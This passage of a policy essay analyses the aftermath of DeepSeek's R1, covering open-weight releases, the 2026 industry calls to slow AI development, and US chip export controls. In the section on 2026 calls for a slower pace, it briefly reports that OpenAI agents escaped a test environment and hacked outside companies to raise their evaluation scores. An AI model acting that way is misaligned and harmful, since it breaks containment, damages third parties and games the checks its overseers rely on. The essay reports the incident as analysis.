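Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this exception, with good reason, because it is a written plan to weaken safeguards in response to a less careful rival. It has the same problem as the marginal-risk assessments of open models, because both measure added risk against a baseline that moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's model enables 1 attack a year with its current safeguards and would enable 5 with weaker ones. With no rival, weakening the safeguards would multiply the total by five. If people already carry out 100 attacks a year with an unguarded open model, the same change raises the total from 101 to 105, which OpenAI could call a small increase.

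Open weights make the exception more likely to apply, since a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. But the exception was a plan for the future, and R1 could not easily have triggered it. OpenAI wrote in the same document that its own most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. R1 was no more capable overall than those models.

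The idea also predates R1. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI's exception names no company, and both firms had many American rivals.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also explains faster testing without citing competition. It says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. The Financial Times reported that month that some testers had been given only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. If the report is right, OpenAI behaved as race models predict, but the report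 does not show how much of the pressure came from DeepSeek rather than Google, Meta or xAI.

### The American turn towards open models

R1's openness had a more visible effect on what American companies published. On 31 January 2025 Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy, though he said this wasn't the company's top priority. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

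OpenAI's release of gpt-oss does not fit the picture of a simple race to the bottom. In July Altman postponed it for more safety tests, saying that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues report that this version performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's High threshold. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models, which were largely Chinese. Earlier releases such as R1's update had therefore already raised the baseline that made gpt-oss look acceptable.

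The US government's support for open models grew too. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. This mostly changed the emphasis of existing policy. A year earlier, under Biden, NTIA had concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and had recommended monitoring them.

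China's leaders treated DeepSeek as a national success. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and one with President Xi Jinping on 17 February. Its Chinese competitor Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and advertised it as better than DeepSeek's V3. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights. In February it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. As in America, it is hard to tell how much of this Alibaba had planned before R1, but launching a model during the country's main holiday suggests some haste.

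By 2026, companies in the United States were campaigning for open weights. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to promote open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the letter came soon after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, with OpenAI joining later.

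The letter says that a few closed models would leave critical technology in a few hands, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in open ones. Commercial interests also played a part, since Nvidia, as Axios points out, benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei objected that weights cannot be recalled once published, and warned about misuse and about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, though his company said it had never advocated a ban. The companies that signed also feared China, but they saw this as a reason to favour openness.

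### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause training. Altman, who had promised after R1 to bring releases forward, now said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

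A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories worried that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down but, as The Decoder notes, did not ask for a pause.

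The statement describes much the same problem as the 2013 model, in which no team can safely become more careful alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could solve it through agreements, but acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. In their model, the risk is lowest when teams do not know their rivals' capabilities, but companies cannot check that a rival has slowed down without learning a good deal about its work.

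Open weights also complicate an agreement to slow AI development. If the leading closed laboratories slowed down, publishers of open models would catch up unless they joined the agreement, and their existing models would stay in circulation even if they joined. However, inspectors could examine a published model without its developer's cooperation.

Governments have made only a small start. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. The agreement doesn't oblige either side to slow down. It counts against the prediction that R1 had locked the two governments into pure rivalry, although it came 20 months after R1's release and after much more serious incidents.

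### V3 and Kimi k1.5

Openness alone does not seem to explain the reaction to R1, since V3 was also open and did not cause a similar one. DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024 and said that training it had cost just $5.6 million, as Quartz notes. Specialists were impressed, but Trump and Altman said nothing about V3 comparable to their comments on R1.

Moonshot AI, by contrast, did not publish the weights of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it announced on the same day as R1. It did publish a technical paper on the model's training, *Kimi k1.5*.

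| | V3 | Kimi k1.5 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 |
| Weights published | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIME 2024 score, from its developer | 39.2% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Widely reported low cost | Yes | No | Yes, largely from V3 |
| Free access | Website; phone app from mid-January | Kimi chatbot, used mostly in China | Website and phone app |
| Public reaction in the United States | Small | Small | Very large |

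V3's open weights and low reported cost were not enough to cause international alarm. Kimi k1.5 did not cause alarm either, although it matched o1 in maths and its Chinese developer explained how it had achieved this. R1 combined ability, openness, a low price and a free app that American users could easily find.

R1 had several advantages over Kimi k1.5 besides its open weights. DeepSeek's app was becoming popular in the United States, R1's API was very cheap, and V3 had already given the company a reputation among developers. Three models are too few to work out how much each of at least four differences contributed to the response. Some of the differences may also have mattered only in combination, for example if open weights made the claims about price more credible.

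The two January launches probably also affected each other. Journalists who wanted to cover Chinese reasoning models could write about R1, so they had less reason to write about Kimi k1.5. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only through its own service, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 might have received more attention. Comparing the two launches therefore probably exaggerates the effect of publishing weights.

R1-Lite, DeepSeek's hosted preview of November 2024, avoids some of these problems as a comparison because it came from the same company and had no competing launch that day. It drew little public attention, but it was also weaker than R1, and DeepSeek did not yet have a phone app. A better comparison would be a closed model as strong and cheap as R1, from a Chinese company with an app popular in the United States, but no such model existed in January 2025.

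The comparisons better support a narrower claim, that R1's openness affected interest in open models more than it affected talk of a race. Amodei's view that he would have written much the same about an API-only R1 is plausible for talk of a race, because that talk was mostly about China's abilities. It is less plausible for Altman's remark about open source or the government's interest in open models as global standards. A closed R1 would have given OpenAI much less reason to publish a model, though it would still have given the company a reason to build better ones.

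## The export-control debate

DeepSeek trained R1 on American chips that US rules no longer allowed companies to sell to China. Some commentators took the model as proof that those rules had failed, and others as a reason to tighten them. Both sides relied on figures for R1's training cost and DeepSeek's chip supply that are easy to misread.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded both of two limits, one on how fast it calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 ran AI calculations as fast as the H100 but needed no licence, because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead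 of 900, and the limit was 600.

The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange limit. The H800 had been legal to sell to China for at most a year, and the new rule did not affect chips that Chinese companies already owned. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly and stayed within the new limits. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes the H20 as worse for training models but better for running them, and argues that the government should have banned it too.

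### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips spent on training by $2, the hourly rent it assumed for an H800. The V3 figures come from that model's technical report, and the R1 figures come from Guo and colleagues.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
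| V3: fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: further training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The R1 total excludes the cost of training V3, the model DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. With V3's training included, the chip time cost about $5.87 million.

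Neither total includes salaries, data or failed experiments. The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research on the model's design and data. Guo and colleagues also tested their methods on a smaller model using older A100 chips, and their total excludes that work.

Outsiders can partly check the V3 figure because DeepSeek published the weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. The weights confirm that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reports training on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training took about

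$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's top speed at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, where the top speed is twice as high, so the reported hours are plausible. But as Amodei points out, nobody outside the company can verify the number of tokens. Twice as many would have meant about twice the cost.

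Amodei accepts the figure and argues that it was unremarkable. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, far less than the billions in popular comparisons. He guesses, as he also told ChinaTalk, that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as Sonnet would have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also thinks V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to account for another factor of about two in training cost, so training it for an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been on trend.

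If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure chosen here for illustration, a model on that trend would have cost $3.75 million, less than V3 did. But the argument depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Amodei also cites a 2020 estimate by his team of 1.68-fold a year, which covered only better algorithms. At that rate, a model on trend would have cost about $8.9 million, more than V3 did.

In a September 2026 advisory, American agencies rightly objected that the $5.6 million figure for training V3 leaves out the cost of distilled data. The Next Web calls this the advisory's sharpest point. But the fees for that data would have been small. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong model's output, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The objection matters more if distillation mainly saved DeepSeek from repeating research that American companies had already paid for. In that case, part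 of the computing behind V3 took place in American data centres, where export controls could not have prevented it.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
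| H100 | 10,000 | Never |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when DeepSeek released R1 |

The chip total remains an outside estimate because DeepSeek has not published an inventory. V3's final training run was cheap, using 2,048 H800s, or about 3% of that total, but the company's full stock of chips was expensive. Amodei estimates that the 50,000 newer chips cost around $1 billion and guesses that the leading American companies had only two to three times as many.

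On these numbers, DeepSeek could have acquired five-sixths of its chips legally, but the H100s are harder to explain. Amodei concludes that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, though he notes Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. "Access" could also mean that DeepSeek rented H100s in another country, which the rules did not then prohibit.

### The case that the controls failed

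*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents R1 as a result "contrary to what export controls promised". It argues that the controls were meant to keep Chinese companies well behind, that DeepSeek nearly caught up despite limited access to the best chips, and that the shortage pushed the company to find more efficient methods.

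Amodei doubts that the export controls were ever designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thinks their purpose is to stop it from getting the millions that he expected much more powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027. If he is right, R1 did not test the policy. But that would also mean the policy could not be tested until later, and officials who hoped to slow Chinese developers sooner had reason to be disappointed.

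V3's design gives the third premise some support. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to manage the exchange of data between chips, and arranged the training so that calculation could continue during the exchange. Engineers had good reason to do this because Nvidia had slowed the H800's connections to satisfy the export rules. It is less clear that the rules made DeepSeek more efficient overall. American companies with better chips were also cutting costs, and nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have worked without the rules.

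The claim that the controls leaked is also in tension with the claim that they spurred efficiency. Scarcity cannot explain DeepSeek's efficiency if the company had nearly all the chips it wanted. If scarcity does explain it, the controls were restricting DeepSeek, even if the result was unwelcome. CSIS concedes that running a model for many users still takes a lot of computing power, and expects this to stop China from offering its AI services worldwide.

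### The case that the controls bind

The most direct evidence for the opposite view comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In July 2024, six months before R1's release, he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He had little obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though a founder may blame a shortage for shortcomings that have other causes.

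Amodei argues that if the controls were useless, DeepSeek would have had a full set of H100s instead of a mixture of older chips, weaker chips and possibly some smuggled ones. Yet he also writes that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained by resources than American companies, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint. His essay therefore supports a claim about the future better than one about January 2025. In a footnote, he expects the gap to grow "greatly" with the next generation of chips.

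### Why the effects take time

Export controls take time to work because old chips keep running. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after the US government banned their sale to China. In a hypothetical example, an American and a Chinese laboratory each start with 50 units of computing power. The American laboratory doubles its total every year, while controls limit the Chinese one to 25 more units a year. After one year the totals are 100 and 75, and a clever Chinese team could make up the difference. After three years the totals are 400 and 125, and the difference would be much harder to make up.

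If export controls take effect with a delay, R1's release in January 2025 is weak evidence about whether they work. But anyone who makes this argument should also say when the effects ought to appear, because otherwise no result could count against the policy. Evidence from the nearly two years since R1's release supports parts of each argument.

In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was only three to six months behind the frontier. This counts against the expectation that export controls would leave Chinese companies far behind, but it is not a clean test of the controls, because the companies found ways around them. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories that trained models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, and large clusters in China built with smuggled hardware.

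There are also signs of a real shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its being trained with less computation than the leading closed models. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the previous year. These accounts fit the view that export controls are constraining these companies, although popular AI services elsewhere also ration use when they lack the chips to meet demand.

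Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train R1's successor on them and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Liang has since told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. By November 2026, DeepSeek was training its next main model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. All three reports rely on unnamed sources.

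If V5 matches the best American models and DeepSeek trained it mainly on Huawei chips, it will be much better evidence against the controls than R1 was. Even then, the supply of chips would remain a problem. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Production is limited partly because other American rules restrict the sale of chip-making equipment. One of China's largest data centres, which holds many of these chips, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

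The controls may meanwhile be improving Huawei's products. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports, again citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek is helping to design future chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long warned of this, arguing that bans protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, while sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out, but China's reaction when the United States did allow sales is a better test of his argument than his motives are.

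### From the Select Committee to the H20

In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and said that its model appeared to run on tens of thousands of restricted chips. But by SemiAnalysis's figures, which the committee reproduced, half of DeepSeek's chips were H20s that Nvidia could still sell to China when R1 came out.

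The committee's evidence of smuggling has similar weaknesses. It says Singapore charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline it cites describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales but received less than 2% of Nvidia's shipments by value. This could indicate smuggling, but a company may also pay from a Singapore office for chips it uses elsewhere.

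The report recommended extending the controls to the H20, restricting remote access to American chips, rewarding people who report violations and requiring chips to reveal their location. It used DeepSeek to argue that China could innovate despite the controls and that the controls should be stricter. These claims are compatible if the controls had too many gaps, as the committee believed.

The committee's report did not cause the first restriction on the H20, which came a week earlier. Nvidia disclosed on 15 April that the government had told it on 9 April that it would need a licence to export the chip. According to Nvidia, the government's reason was the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use the chips. R1 may well have contributed, since the committee's leaders had cited DeepSeek in January when they pressed the White House for stricter controls, but this is an inference from the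 timing and the lobbying.

The Trump administration reversed the decision three months later, so if R1 had convinced the government that selling China such chips was unsafe, that view did not last. Nvidia announced in July that it would resume H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

### The H200 and the rules of late 2026

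In December 2025 President Trump went much further, saying Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing speed. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a rule published in January 2026 had the government review each licence application instead of presuming it would refuse. The rule capped sales to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and required the chips to be tested in the United States. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for onward shipment.

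Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, said that such sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang, who had lobbied for the change, had made a similar argument. The reasons officials gave were about American industry, though both sides could have cited R1, either as proof that China was already capable or as a warning against selling it more.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending in October, and said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

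Beijing's refusal weakens Huang's claim that sales would keep China dependent, though he could reply that Beijing had learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on Nvidia. The refusal also complicates Amodei's claim that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, since the Chinese government turned away more than half a million that Washington was willing to sell.

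On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access, as the Select Committee had recommended 19 months earlier. Overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence, and existing centres have 90 days to get one, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links the rule to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows the law. The department said it wanted to stop companies from evading existing controls through other countries, so any connection with DeepSeek is again inferred.

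Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that his company had not knowingly broken the rules (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). Congress is considering several bills (*Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, The Business Times). The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales to China. Another bill on remote access has passed the House.

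It is too early to judge the November rule, because if export controls take time to have an effect, models released in the next few months will still depend heavily on computing power that Chinese companies obtained before it. A Shanghai investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* called the combined restrictions a "total lockdown" in the short term. According to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, CNBC reported that the restrictions could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027.

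### If DeepSeek had kept the weights

Much of this debate would probably have followed an API-only release too, because it was about China's ability, DeepSeek's costs and its chips, none of which depended on the weights being public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying at the December 2026 hearing that the race with China was "not some esoteric debate about open or closed systems". The policies governments adopted were about hardware and would have applied equally to a Chinese company with a closed model.

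The open weights made both R1's low price and DeepSeek's account of its chips easier to believe, because a sceptic could not claim that the company was hiding a much larger model.

Releasing the weights also weakened one effect of the controls. If DeepSeek had offered R1 only on its own servers, a shortage of chips would have limited how many people could use it, the bottleneck that CSIS described. With the weights public, Microsoft could run R1 in American data centres equipped with chips that DeepSeek could not buy. Inside China, Huawei's cloud service was offering R1 on Ascend chips within two weeks of the model's release. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, so the release may also have increased demand for the chip that the United States restricted in April.

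Publishing the methods had a different effect, because American companies could use them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepSeek has a third as many chips as an American rival and discovers a technique that doubles what each chip can do. While the technique is secret, DeepSeek has the equivalent of two-thirds of its rival's computing power. Once the rival adopts it, the ratio falls back to one-third. By publishing its methods, DeepSeek therefore gave up some of the advantage that had made the controls look ineffective, and it would have done so even if it had kept R1's weights private.
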